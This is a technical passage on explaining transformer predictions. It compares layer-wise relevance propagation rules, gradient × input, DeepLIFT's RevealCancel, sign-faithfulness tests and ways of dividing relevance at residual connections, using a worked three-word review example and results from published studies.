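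Samek and colleagues treat the factor multiplying each activation as constant, arguing that it depends only weakly on any single input because it contains two nested sums. This makes the approximation plausible, but it doesn't establish which root point is the right one to compare the input with. Deep Taylor Decomposition is more useful for stating what a rule compares the input with than for proving that the rule is correct.

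### Relevance absorbed by bias terms

Most linear layers also add a bias, a learned constant that doesn't depend on the input. If z_j includes a bias b_j, the 0-rule passes on only

Σ_i R_i←j = R_j · (1 − b_j / z_j)

and the bias absorbs the rest. Suppose the 0.5 in the review came from a bias instead of the class token. The words would still get +1.0, 0 and −1.2, but these now sum to −0.2 for a logit of +0.3.

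One remedy, used by Achtibat and colleagues, is to count the bias as an extra neuron with a constant activation of one. Its relevance is then included in the total, even though no token receives it. The alternative is to spread the bias's share equally over the inputs. The words then get +1.17, +0.17 and −1.03, which sum to 0.3 before rounding, but "and" now has a positive score even though it contributed nothing. When a bias is large, a user has to choose between scores that sum to the output and scores that reflect only the words.

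### Gradient × input as an LRP rule

Gradient × input looks like a different kind of method, since it differentiates the whole network at once, but Ali and colleagues show how to write it as a propagation rule. With f as the target score, apply it to the inputs x_i and the outputs y_j of any one layer:

R(x_i) = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i and R(y_j) = y_j · ∂f/∂y_j

The chain rule gives ∂f/∂x_i = Σ_j (∂y_j/∂x_i) · (∂f/∂y_j). Multiplying by x_i and replacing ∂f/∂y_j with R(y_j)/y_j gives

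R(x_i) = Σ_j (∂y_j/∂x_i) · (x_i / y_j) · R(y_j)

In a linear layer, ∂y_j/∂x_i is the weight, and the formula becomes the 0-rule. An active ReLU has slope 1 and returns its input, so relevance passes through unchanged. Applying the 0-rule throughout a ReLU network is therefore the same as computing gradient × input.

The 0-rule then shares the weakness of gradients, which in deep networks change erratically from one input to the next and make heatmaps noisy. Achtibat and colleagues saw this noise clearly in vision transformers but not in language models, and used the γ-rule only for the linear layers of the vision transformers.

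The equivalence also shows when the 0-rule becomes unstable. If every layer follows gradient × input, R(y_j)/y_j is a derivative, which doesn't have to grow as y_j approaches zero. Scores like +30 and −36 require a neuron that gets substantial relevance despite a tiny output, which can happen when a bias's share is spread equally.

Since the formula works layer by layer, one can test each operation for conservation by comparing Σ_i R(x_i) with Σ_j R(y_j). For many operations, it is enough to check how the outputs change when all inputs are doubled. If the outputs grow by a factor of 2^k, gradient × input passes down k times the relevance it received.

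- A linear layer without bias doubles its outputs, so k = 1 and relevance is conserved.
- A product of two activations quadruples, so k = 2 and relevance doubles. This is why gradient × input gave the three-word review a total of 0.1 instead of 0.3 when the attention weights counted as inputs.
- Layer normalisation divides by the standard deviation, which doubles too. Its output stays the same, so k = 0 and the relevance passed down sums to zero.

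The last result is exact only without the small constant that real models add to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. Ali and colleagues include this constant and find that conservation still fails badly when the constant is small compared with the variance. They find that two parts of a transformer break conservation, layer normalisation and the attention heads, and they replace the rule in both.

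### Why the rules don't carry over to transformers

The standard rules rest on two properties of ReLU networks that transformers lack.

The first assumption is that activations are never negative. BERT and the original vision transformer use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU whose output dips to about −0.17 for moderately negative inputs. Suppose a neuron has contributions of +1.0 and −1.2, which sum to −0.2. A ReLU neuron would output zero and have no relevance to redistribute, but a GELU neuron outputs −0.08 and may have some. The γ-rule with γ = 0.2 then raises the positive term to 1.2, so the denominator becomes zero and the rule fails. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (2024) describes a generalised γ-rule for such cases, which strengthens the negative terms when the neuron's sum is negative. In this example, the denominator becomes 1.0 − 1.44 = −0.44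 instead of zero.

Negative inputs also make the z⁺-rule ambiguous. Montavon and colleagues keep the positive weights, whereas the αβ-rule keeps the positive products of input and weight. The two versions agree only when the inputs are positive.

GELU also breaks conservation under gradient × input. It turns a relevance of 1 into 1.29 when GELU's input is 1, and into −0.53 when the input is −1. LRP avoids this by passing relevance through GELU unchanged.

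The second property is that each neuron adds up separate terms, one per input, before applying a function to the sum. Bach and colleagues state that their rules apply directly only to layers of this form. Attention instead multiplies activations, queries by keys and attention weights by values, and a product has no separate term for each factor.

Researchers had already handled products in the LSTM, a recurrent network in which gates multiply signals by values between 0 and 1. Samek and colleagues describe three ways to divide a product's relevance: all of it to the signal, half to each factor, or shares in proportion to the factors' values. All three conserve relevance, so choosing between them requires another criterion. In experiments on standard LSTMs, giving all the relevance to the signal clearly worked best. An attention weight resembles a gate on the value it multiplies, but in the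 product of a query and a key, neither factor is obviously the gate.

Voita and colleagues applied LRP to a transformer early on, in 2019. They avoided part of the problem by propagating relevance from the output of a translation model only as far as its attention heads. They used this partial LRP to rank the heads by importance, but it does not score the input tokens. According to Achtibat and colleagues, a later variant by Voita's group could become numerically unstable at the softmax and did not conserve relevance in matrix products.

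## Positive and negative contributions

The five LRP rules give "awful" scores from −1.20 to 0, and four of them conserve the logit exactly. Choosing between them requires defining a negative contribution. The sign of a contribution depends on which score is being explained and which input the actual input is compared with.

### The reference input

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, make the comparison explicit. In their method, DeepLIFT, the user picks a reference input x⁰, and the contributions C_i to the target score S must satisfy

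Σ_i C_i = S(x) − S(x⁰)

A token's contribution is negative if having the token instead of its reference lowered the target score. The equation determines a token's contribution if only that token differs from its reference. When several tokens differ, the equation determines only the sum of their contributions, so each method needs a rule for dividing that sum among them.

Here are the contributions in the three-word review when one word changes at a time. The third column assumes a mask token that receives the same attention as the word it replaces and contributes +0.5 to the logit.

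| Word | Value set to zero | Replaced with a mask | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | +1.0 | +0.75 | +2.20 |
| "and" | 0 | −0.05 | +0.02 |
| "awful" | −1.2 | −1.40 | −1.87 |

"Good" and "awful" keep their signs, but "and" is neutral, negative or positive depending on the comparison. Deletion makes it positive because the softmax hands its weight to the other two words, whose combined effect is negative. If a word has attention weight a and counts v toward the logit, and the attention output as a whole adds o, then the word's contribution under deletion is

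C = a · (v − o) / (1 − a)

Deletion therefore compares each word with the average, here −0.2, rather than with zero. A mildly critical word with v = −0.1 would have a negative contribution relative to zero and a positive one under deletion, and both signs are correct because they are measured against different baselines.

Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to choose a reference by asking what they want to measure differences against. For handwritten digits they used an image of zeros, the background, and for DNA the average frequency of each letter. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) explain in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* that white pixels in an image differ a lot from a black reference and black pixels hardly at all, so a black object gets almost no score even if the model relies on it. For text, Liang and colleagues replace all the tokens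 they want to explain with the end-of-sequence token, so their signs mean support or opposition relative to that token.

### The target score

So far the target has been the logit for "positive". Suppose the classifier also has a logit for "negative", to which "good" contributes −0.8, "awful" +0.4 and the class token +0.6, for a total of 0.2. The class token raises the "positive" logit by 0.5 and the "negative" logit by 0.6, so if the target is the "positive" logit minus the "negative" logit, the class token's contribution is −0.1.

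For one token and a chosen class c, the three common targets differ in what they subtract:

- One logit: C(c)
- The difference from another class d: C(c) − C(d)
- The log-probability, for small changes: C(c) − Σ_k p_k · C(k), where p_k is the probability of class k

The last two always have the same sign when there are two classes, but their signs may differ when there are more, since a token can favour c over d and favour a third class even more.

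A single logit is the riskiest target, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Shrikumar and colleagues correct for this by subtracting a token's mean contribution over all classes. They still prefer logits to probabilities because probabilities level off near 1. If one input adds 50 to a logit that starts at zero, the probability rises from 0.5 to almost 1 and the input gets a contribution of 0.5, but if two inputs add 100 each, they get only 0.25 each.

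The effect can be large in language models. GPT-2's raw logit for the next token is around −100, and because LRP scores sum to the target, they end up distributing this arbitrary offset across the tokens. Chen and colleagues ranked tokens with AttnLRP, the LRP variant of Achtibat and colleagues, and checked whether removing high-scoring tokens first hurt the prediction more than removing low-scoring ones first. With the raw logit as the target, this was true in 6% of sentences. After they subtracted the average logit over the vocabulary, it was true in 99%.

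### One token with opposing effects

A token can also raise the target score along one path through the network and lower it along another. In the review example, if a second attention head attended to "good" and subtracted 0.7 from the logit, the word's total contribution would be +1.0 − 0.7 = +0.3. This total is correct, but a word with only a single effect of +0.3 would have the same total.

Parts of a real model can make opposing contributions to the same output. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines prompts that forbid a language model to use a certain word, and splits that word's logit into contributions from each layer's attention and feed-forward parts. Attention lowers the logit in the last layers, while the feed-forward parts raise it in every late layer, whether or not the model obeys.

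Chen and colleagues studied how GPT-2 completes "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", which should continue with "Alice". Earlier research had found some attention heads that copy names to the output and others that suppress a repeated name, so the second "Bob" both raises and lowers the prediction of "Bob". Their method, UNPACK, traces the logit back through the network with the attention weights and activations held at their actual values. They scored contributions to the logit of "Bob" minus that of "Alice", as a share of the total positive score. The first "Bob" got +22.2% and the second +7.3%. In control sentences with no repeated name, the name in the position of the second "Bob" got +23.9% for predicting itself and +8.7% for predicting a different name.

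Suppression had thus cancelled roughly all the benefit of copying, but the second "Bob" still had a positive score. Without the control sentences, the suppression would go unnoticed. In five Pythia models of 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the same token scored +1.5%, −18.1%, −39.6%, +3.4% and −29.3%. Its score was always far below that of the first "Bob", but its sign varied between models. The true values are unknown, so the comparison can't show which attribution method gets the sizes right.

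### How methods lose the sign

Attention weights and attention rollout contain no negative numbers. Other methods, such as multiplying attention by the length of the value vector, compute vectors but keep only their length and discard their direction. Information Flow Routes, which Chen and colleagues tested alongside their own method, measures how close each part of a sum is to the whole and sets negative results to zero. Its scores also don't depend on the target. In the control sentences, it gave a name 7.2% whether the target was that same name or a different one.

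A third group of methods computes signed scores and deletes the negative ones. Transformer Attribution does this in every layer, which can also remove positive contributions. In "not awful", for example, the word "not" may weaken a neuron that lowers the "positive" logit. The two negative effects combine into a positive one, so "not" raises the logit. Deleting negative scores in each layer removes this contribution, which would remain if they were deleted only at the end.

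Guided Backpropagation, an older method for image networks, discards negative gradients on the way back through each ReLU. Shrikumar and colleagues multiplied its scores by the input and tested them on a network that detects two DNA patterns, GATA1 and TAL1. The resulting scores for TAL1 were positive even when the target was the presence of GATA1.

### Discarding, netting or separating

Discarding negative terms within a layer while conserving relevance also reduces the positive scores. Under the z⁺-rule, the review's "good" gets +0.20 instead of +1.0, and the class token gets +0.10 instead of +0.5. These reductions total 1.2, the amount that "awful" subtracted, so "good" looks like weak evidence only because "awful" was strong. Deng and colleagues proved the general result that Deep Taylor Decomposition, which they identify with this rule, distributes the effect of the negative inputs among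 the positive ones. Clipping the finished scores instead would leave "good" at +1.0, but the scores would sum to 1.5 for a logit of 0.3.

Clipping negative contributions prevents cancellation in the denominators and makes the maps easier to read. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) compares image maps with and without negative scores, after subtracting each location's average over the classes. The signed maps were sometimes better at placing their highest point on the right object, but they matched the object less well overall because they also showed prominent areas of counter-evidence, which clipping removed. This is a good reason to clip when the aim is to locate an object, but clipping doesn't help someone who wants to know what counted against the prediction.

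Keeping the negative scores also allows new measurements. Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps---and What Hurts*, divide an image's total positive attribution by its total negative attribution. They expect this ratio to shift when someone has manipulated the image to fool the classifier. On photographs with several objects, their maps showed positive attribution for the queried object and negative attribution for the others.

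Netting adds positive and negative effects into one signed number, as gradient × input and the 0-rule do. The scores can sum to the target, and "awful" keeps its −1.2, but the total doesn't show a token's opposing effects separately. To rank tokens, Cunningham and Muça Cirone also net across positions by averaging a token's contribution over its own and all later positions, so agreement with the attention output at one position can cancel opposition at another.

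Netting also causes numerical problems when a method divides by the net sum. UNPACK avoids this by setting a floor on the denominator of 0.8 times the sum of the absolute values. In a test on 15 short prompts, its rankings passed on 8 without a floor, which is no better than chance, and on all 15 with a floor of at least 0.2 times that sum. But when the floor applies, conservation fails. For the review, the absolute values sum to 2.7, so the denominator is 2.16 instead of 0.3. If the method divided the logit in this way, "good" would get +0.14 and "awful" −0.17, and the scores would sum to 0.04.

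DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule keeps positive and negative changes apart as they pass through the network. For a neuron with activation function f, let Δx⁺ be the sum of the positive changes to its input relative to the reference x⁰, and Δx⁻ the sum of the negative ones. The rule measures the effect of the positive changes twice, once without the negative changes and once with them, and takes the average:

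Δy⁺ = ½ · [f(x⁰ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰)] + ½ · [f(x⁰ + Δx⁻ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁻)]

Δy⁻ follows by swapping the plus and minus signs in the superscripts. These are the Shapley values of the two groups.

Suppose a ReLU neuron with a reference of zero receives +1.0 from "good" and −1.2 from "awful". The sum is −0.2, so the neuron outputs zero. DeepLIFT's simpler Rescale rule, which nets the two, gives both words zero. RevealCancel gives

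Δy⁺ = ½ · (1.0 − 0) + ½ · (0 − 0) = +0.5

Δy⁻ = ½ · (0 − 0) + ½ · (0 − 1.0) = −0.5

The scores still sum to the neuron's output, but they now show that "awful" blocked "good". Shrikumar and colleagues give another example, a small network that returns the smaller of two inputs. For inputs of 3 and 2, Rescale and gradient × input give all the credit to the 2, while RevealCancel gives each input a score of 1.

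However, if a neuron is inactive because its input was only noise, RevealCancel gives the noise a score. Shrikumar and colleagues saw both the benefit and the drawback of RevealCancel. When they erased up to 20% of the pixels in handwritten digits to turn an 8 into a 3 or a 6, the pixels selected using RevealCancel worked better than those selected using the other backpropagation methods. Using Rescale in some layers made the results worse. On DNA, using Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel only in the layer above them gave less noisy scores than using RevealCancel throughout.

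RevealCancel also adds the two streams at the input, so the user still sees one number per token. Its published rules cover linear layers and functions of a single input, but not the softmax or the products in attention. Many users won't have RevealCancel available, since Captum's *DeepLift*, a PyTorch implementation, supports only Rescale.

### The faithfulness violation test

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, proposed a direct check of the sign. Take the token x* with the largest absolute score w(x*), remove it, and record the change in the model's confidence in the class it had predicted:

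ΔC = confidence(x) − confidence(x without x*)

Removing the token should lower the confidence if its score w(x*) is positive and raise it if the score is negative. The test counts a violation whenever w(x*) and ΔC, the drop in confidence, have opposite signs.

They applied it to nine attribution methods on six tasks: sentiment, topic classification, paraphrase detection, inference, question answering about text, and question answering about images. These covered nine datasets and eight model architectures, two of them transformers. They removed tokens by deleting them, by setting the attention to them to zero, and by replacing them with a mask token (or a zero vector for an image region), then averaged the results.

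The table compares raw attention with attention multiplied by its gradient, by the gradient's sign alone, and by the gradient's magnitude alone, to show what the sign adds. It gives the share of inputs with a violation.

| Score | Yelp reviews | AGNews articles | VQA 2.0 image questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Attention × size of gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
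| Attention × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a score's ability to express sign is crucial, and the full product does far better than the other scores. But scores that use only the size of the gradient had fewer violations than the sign-only scores on all three datasets, even though they can never be negative. The size probably helps to pick a token that matters a lot to the predicted class, and such a token usually supports that class.

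The Yelp and AGNews results come from recurrent and convolutional networks with an attention layer on top. Averaged over all datasets, the violation rates are much higher for the transformers:

| Method | Other attention models | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.425 | 0.468 |
| Raw attention | 0.309 | 0.454 |
| Attention × length of value vector | 0.244 | 0.423 |
| Gradient × input | 0.121 | 0.501 |
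| Integrated gradients | 0.095 | 0.419 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.069 | 0.287 |
| Partial LRP | not applicable | 0.461 |
| Attention rollout | not applicable | 0.434 |
| Transformer Attribution | not applicable | 0.265 |
| GAE | not applicable | 0.212 |

In this test on transformers, attention rollout and partial layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) were hardly better than random scores. Gradient × input was slightly worse than random, even though its scores are signed. The two best methods were Transformer Attribution and Generic Attention Explainability (GAE), which combines attention weights with their gradients across all layers. Both set negative terms to zero. Signed scores can therefore have the wrong signs, and a method can do well on this test without producing negative scores.

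Depth may be part of the reason, since violations rose for almost every method when Liu and colleagues added non-linear layers to their smaller text models. The transformer results cover only two models that answer questions about images, so the exact rates may not hold for language models.

### Why other tests missed the wrong signs

Most tests of faithfulness remove many tokens and average the results. Liu and colleagues used four tests for comparison: removing the top 5% to 50% of tokens, keeping the top 5% to 50%, masking up to 90%, and comparing absolute scores with absolute changes in the output. The last ignores signs by design. In the other three, a wrong sign on the top token has little effect on the average because the tokens that follow often have the right sign. When Liu and colleagues grouped inputs by how often a method got the sign wrong, all four tests gave nearly the same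 scores to the best and worst groups. On the transformers, raw attention beat attention × gradient on the masking test (0.477 to 0.538, where lower is better), although it got the sign wrong far more often.

Newer tests can also miss negative contributions. The deletion test in *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) removes tokens in order of absolute score and records the lowest likelihood reached so far. In the review, it would remove "awful" first. The logit would jump from 0.3 to 2.17, but the recorded curve would stay flat, as if the word had no effect. Liang and colleagues rank tokens by signed score in one of their two deletion tests but set negative scores to zero in the other.

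### What a violation does and doesn't prove

The violation test checks only one token per input. Rollout passes it on the three-word review because its top-scoring word is "good", and deleting "good" lowers the logit from 0.3 to −1.9. Rollout also gives "awful" a positive score, but the test doesn't check that score. Since the target is always the class the model predicted, a method that gives every token a positive score will often be right about its top token. A low violation rate is therefore only weak evidence about a method's negative scores, though it is good evidence about the top token.

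A violation doesn't always mean the score is wrong, because a score that is correct for fixed attention weights can differ in sign from the effect of deletion. Removal can also produce an input unlike anything in the training data, and the model's output on it may be poor evidence about the original prediction. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and average over three kinds of removal to reduce the problem. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a removal is valid only if the model's training covered inputs altered in that way. Replacing words with a mask token meets this standard in a model trained on masked text, but deleting words or switching off attention to them usually doesn't.

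Words whose effect is known in advance allow a more direct test of negative scores. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) takes sentences that contain exactly one word from a list of positive and negative words and deletes that word, so no other listed word remains to carry sentiment. Removing a positive word should lower the "positive" logit relative to the "negative" one. The paper uses the original and shortened sentences to check scores for features inside a model, but they would work equally well for tokens. The expected sign is based on what the word means to people, so a correct explanation will fail the test if the model processes the word differently.

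## Dividing relevance at a residual connection

A method that works backward from the target score has to divide relevance at every residual connection. The connection computes y = u + v, where u is the copied input and v is the output of the attention or feed-forward layer. Relevance assigned to u stays with the same token, while relevance assigned to v passes back through the layer, and an attention layer can move it to other tokens. The division therefore affects how much relevance a token keeps and how much goes to its context.

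Suppose one entry of these vectors has u = 10 and v = −9, so that y = 1, and y has a relevance of 1. Attention rollout assumes a fixed equal split, which gives 0.5 to u and 0.5 to v. The split would be the same if v were +9 or 0.

The 0-rule of LRP divides the relevance in proportion to the two terms:

R_u = u / (u + v) · R = 10

R_v = v / (u + v) · R = −9

These scores sum to 1, and their opposite signs show that the layer's output partly cancelled the copied input. But their absolute values add up to 19. If v were −9.9 and y still had a relevance of 1, the scores would be 100 and −99.

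### Rescaling the two branches

Chefer and colleagues ran into such large scores when they extended LRP to transformers for their method, Transformer Attribution. They illustrate the problem with two-entry vectors:

u = (e^a, e^b), v = (1 − e^a, 1 − e^b), R = (1, 1)

Both entries of u + v equal 1, so the 0-rule assigns relevances e^a and e^b to u, and 1 − e^a and 1 − e^b to v. These four relevances always sum to 2, but with a = 10, one entry of u has relevance 22,026 and the matching entry of v has −22,025. Setting a ≈ 2.3 gives the pair 10 and −9.

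Their remedy rescales each branch as a whole. Let S be the total relevance that arrives at the addition, and let S_u and S_v be the totals that the 0-rule gives to the two branches. Each entry of u then gets

R̄_u = R_u · |S_u| / (|S_u| + |S_v|) · S / S_u

and each entry of v gets the same expression with u and v exchanged. Chefer and colleagues prove two properties:

- The rescaled scores still sum to S. Adding up the entries of u gives S · |S_u| / (|S_u| + |S_v|), and the corresponding fractions for u and v sum to one.
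- Each branch's total lies between 0 and S, because each fraction lies between 0 and 1. This assumes that S is positive, as it is in their method, which starts with a relevance of 1.

The same formula also repairs matrix products in attention, where the total would otherwise double, by halving the relevance of both factors.

For u = 10 and v = −9, the scores are 10/19 ≈ 0.53 and 9/19 ≈ 0.47. They are now small, but the branch that opposed the target has a positive score. This is unavoidable because the second property doesn't allow a branch to have a negative total.

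At an addition, S_u and S_v sum to S, so the formula leaves both branches unchanged when both sums are positive. If one is negative, the formula multiplies the positive branch by S / (|S_u| + |S_v|) and the negative branch by the negative of that factor, which reverses the sign of every entry in the negative branch.

In the three-word review, the class token's copied vector added 0.5 to the logit and attention added −0.2, for a total of 0.3. After rescaling, the copy gets 0.21 and attention gets +0.09. If the 0-rule then divides the 0.09 among the words, "good" gets −0.43 and "awful" gets +0.51, the opposite of their true signs. The complete method combines such scores with gradients, but the scores may already have the wrong sign.

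The bound also applies only to the totals. For u = (10, −8.5) and v = (−9, 9.5), with a relevance of 1 on each entry of the sum, the branch totals are 1.5 and 0.5. Both are positive, so the formula leaves all four large scores unchanged.

The scores in a branch can also change abruptly when their total is close to zero. Suppose S = 1 and the 0-rule gives the two entries of v the scores 5 and −4.99. Their total is positive, so the scores stay the same. If the second score were −5.01, the total would be slightly negative and the scores would become −4.90 and 4.91.

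It is unclear how much the rescaling helps in practice. In their ablation study, Chefer and colleagues replaced the gradients or used only one layer, but kept the rescaling in every variant.

### When large scores are a problem

In the exponential example, each entry's relevance equals its activation. The scores are huge only because the model itself adds and subtracts huge numbers.

The same holds more generally for gradient × input, which Ali and colleagues rewrote as a propagation rule. If g is the derivative of the target score with respect to y, the relevance of y is (u + v) · g. The 0-rule then gives u

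u / (u + v) · (u + v) · g = u · g

The sum in the denominator cancels, so the ratios don't compound across layers. If u + v were 0.01 instead of 1, the relevance arriving at the sum would be proportionally smaller, and u would still get 10 · g.

Software can use this to avoid the division. Ali and colleagues hold certain terms constant and then run ordinary gradient × input. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) similarly computes ε-rule scores for a forecasting model by multiplying each input by a modified gradient from one backward pass.

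Large scores of opposite sign can therefore correctly describe large activations that cancel, and clipping or rescaling the scores removes information about what the model computed.

A different, numerical failure occurs when a rule gives substantial relevance to an activation close to zero. Achtibat and colleagues point out that the problem only becomes visible one step further back, when the next rule divides by that activation.

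Giving each branch a fixed half of the relevance can cause this failure. Suppose u = 0.99, v = 0.01 and the relevance to be divided is 1. Then v receives 0.5, which is 50 times its activation. If the layer computed 0.01 as 5 − 4.99, the 0-rule inside the layer assigns relevances of 250 and −249.5 to the two terms. If the 0-rule had also divided the relevance at the residual connection, v would have received 0.01, and the two terms would have received 5 and −4.99.

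The rescaling by Chefer and colleagues doesn't have this flaw, because it multiplies all entries of a branch by the same factor, so an entry with zero relevance stays at zero. However, their method starts with a relevance of 1 for the chosen class, whatever its logit. If the logit is 0.01, the starting relevance is 100 times the activation, which makes the scores under the 0-rule 100 times larger without changing their order.

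Achtibat and colleagues excluded the LRP rules of Transformer Attribution from their comparison because the rules were numerically unstable. But they trace the instability to the softmax rule, so it provides little evidence about residual connections.

### Balancing the gradient inside the layer

Gradient × input can divide relevance correctly at the addition and still lose or double one branch's share further back. Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, studied this problem in vision transformers. They call a function FullGrad-complete if gradient × input accounts for all of its output once the biases count as inputs too:

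f(x) = Σ_i x_i · ∂f/∂x_i + Σ_k b_k · ∂f/∂b_k

The sum of two FullGrad-complete functions is provably FullGrad-complete, so adding a copy of the input preserves the property. A ReLU network with residual connections also has it, except at the points where a ReLU switches on or off. Transformers lose it because of attention, layer normalisation, products of activations, and smooth activation functions such as GELU.

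Suppose again that u gets 10 and v gets −9, and that the layer normalises its input before processing it. Under gradient × input, layer normalisation passes back a total of almost zero, as an earlier section explained. The layer therefore contributes almost nothing to the total at its input, while the copy contributes its full 10, so the total is about 10 instead of 1. If the layer multiplied two linear functions of its input, the −9 would double to −18 and the total would be −8.

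LibraGrad corrects these imbalances in the backward pass without changing the model's predictions. It treats the attention weights, the divisor in layer normalisation, and the gate in GELU (the factor by which GELU multiplies its input) as constants. Ali and colleagues had already treated the attention weights and the divisor this way. Where a feed-forward layer multiplies two branches, LibraGrad halves the gradient of each. With these changes, each part of the network and the network as a whole are FullGrad-complete.

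Mehri and colleagues tested the corrections on the vision transformer ViT-B, using 1,000 images from each of four datasets. They covered image patches in order of score, highest first, and measured how much the predictions worsened. For gradient × input, the average result rose only from 37.0 to 38.1, where higher is better, and the result on medical X-rays fell from 25.5 to 21.6. For FullGrad+, which adds up gradient × input over all layers and includes the biases, the average rose from 48.1 to 62.8.

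Restoring conservation thus helped a method that combines many layers far more than it helped gradient × input computed only at the input. This may be because gradients in deep vision transformers are noisy, and the corrections restore the total relevance without necessarily removing the noise.

### Dividing by size

Another approach is to measure how large each branch is. The share from other tokens that Kobayashi and colleagues measured in BERT is a ratio of this kind, which they call the mixing ratio:

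r = ‖context‖ / (‖context‖ + ‖self‖)

Here ‖context‖ and ‖self‖ are the lengths of the parts of the block's output that come from other tokens and from the token itself. The ratio is low mostly because of the residual connection. In BERT-base, it is 85.2% when calculated from the lengths of the attention vectors alone. Including the input copied by the residual connection lowers it to 22.3%, and also including layer normalisation lowers it to 18.8%.

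Kobayashi and colleagues found two reasons why attention adds so little. The value and output matrices shrink the vectors, multiplying their length by an estimated 0.88 in BERT-base and 0.80 in BERT-large. Attention also puts much of its weight on vectors that are already short. In the smallest BERT models, the matrices lengthen the vectors, by a factor of 1.86 in BERT-tiny, which is consistent with the higher mixing ratios in those models.

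A fixed share would not suit even one model, because the ratio ranges from 1.3% to 61.3% across tokens and layers of BERT-base. It tends to be higher in early layers. In the middle and later layers, it is higher for masked words, which the model must predict from context.

These lengths also suggest that cancellation as strong as 10 against −9 is uncommon for whole vectors in these attention blocks. At a ratio of 22.3%, the context vector is only 29% as long as the token's own vector, so it can cancel at most that share of the token vector's length. Individual entries of the vectors can still cancel completely, and the study did not cover feed-forward layers.

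Besides lacking a sign, the mixing ratio has two drawbacks as a rule for dividing relevance. It includes a token's attention to itself in ‖self‖, so it doesn't separate u from v exactly. It also doesn't depend on the target, so a long vector gets a large share even if it is perpendicular to the gradient and has no effect on the chosen logit.

Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, divide relevance by size for each entry separately:

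R_u = |u| / (|u| + |v|) · R

R_v = |v| / (|u| + |v|) · R

This also gives 0.53 and 0.47 in the example, but it limits every entry, not just the totals. The negative branch again becomes positive. That matters less in their method because the z⁺-rule they use in the other layers produces no negative relevance.

They compared the options on ResNet-50, an image network with residual connections but no attention. A heatmap scores higher if the model quickly recognises the image as the top-ranked pixels are added and quickly stops recognising it as they are removed. Dividing relevance according to size scored 0.545, and using a fixed half scored 0.517. When they sent no relevance through the unchanged copies, the score was 0.510 with either rule.

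The copies therefore seem worth including, but the differences are small and come from a single run on 1,000 images. In a separate comparison, rounding the finished heatmap to a few levels had a much larger effect, raising the score from 0.376 to 0.510.

*Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* normalises the contributions from the two branches before adding them, because its heatmaps for ResNet showed artifacts when the contributions differed in magnitude. This may produce a cleaner map, but it discards some of the information that Otsuki and colleagues use to divide the relevance.

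Ali and colleagues use the ordinary gradient for the addition at a residual connection, which amounts to the 0-rule. So Otsuki and colleagues aren't quite right to say, citing Ali and colleagues, that earlier LRP work on transformers ignored residual connections.

### GradSkip

GradSkip adds the gradient to the measure of size, so that the division can depend on the target class. Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*. Let O_l be the output of block l and G_l the derivative of the class score with respect to it. The share that goes through attention is

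β_main = Σ |G_l · O_l| / (Σ |G_l · O_l| + Σ |G_l · O_(l−1)|)

where the sums run over all patches and vector entries. The skip connection gets the rest, β_skip = 1 − β_main. Relevance then moves back one block by

R_(l−1) = β_main · Wᵀ · R_l + β_skip · R_l

W is an attention matrix that also reflects the lengths of the patch vectors, with each row scaled to sum to one. GradSkip builds it by averaging the heads, and each head's weight depends half on the gradients at the patches it attends to and half on how concentrated its attention is. All relevances are nonnegative, so the map can't show evidence against the class.

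According to the paper, O_l is the output of the whole block, which already contains the copied input. The formula for β_main therefore compares u + v with u, but a true division between u and v should compare v with u. The table shows the share of v under four rules for u = 10, a relevance of 1 and a gradient of 1.

| Layer's result v | Fixed half | 0-rule | By absolute size | GradSkip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
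| −9 | 0.50 | −9.00 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| +9 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.66 |

A layer that adds nothing gets half of the relevance, and a layer that cancels nine tenths of its input gets less than a tenth. Buratti and colleagues intend the opposite. They write that blocks which mostly copy their input should send most relevance through the skip connection. Replacing O_l with O_l − O_(l−1) in the formula would achieve this and give 0.47, 0 and 0.47 in the table.

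GradSkip also uses one β_main for all patches in a layer, although the mixing ratios in BERT vary widely between tokens.

Before computing these shares, GradSkip rescales the gradients so that every layer's gradients have the same overall size. Buratti and colleagues say this promotes FullGrad-completeness, but it doesn't change the map, except through the tiny constants that prevent division by zero. The rescaling multiplies all gradients in a layer by the same number, which cancels in β_main because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. It also cancels in the starting relevance, the head weights and W, because GradSkip normalises each of them.

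GradSkip also follows only the patches, while a standard vision transformer computes its prediction from the class token after the last block. The derivatives for the patches are zero at that point, so the formulas for the starting relevance and the last block's β_main would divide zero by zero. An implementation has to start earlier or treat this case separately. Buratti and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out the class token may discard useful information.

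GradSkip's ablation study varies only the head weights, on ViT-Base with ImageNet images, so it doesn't test the division at the skip connection. When removed pixels were filled with the mean colour, the insertion–deletion score was 0.45 with both criteria for the heads, 0.33 with concentration alone and 0.35 with gradients alone. Without the threshold that ignores weak gradient scores, it was 0.37. Since no variant replaced β_main with a fixed half or with a share based on v, GradSkip's good benchmark results may come entirely from how it weights the heads.

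## Transformer Attribution: relevance and gradients combined across layers

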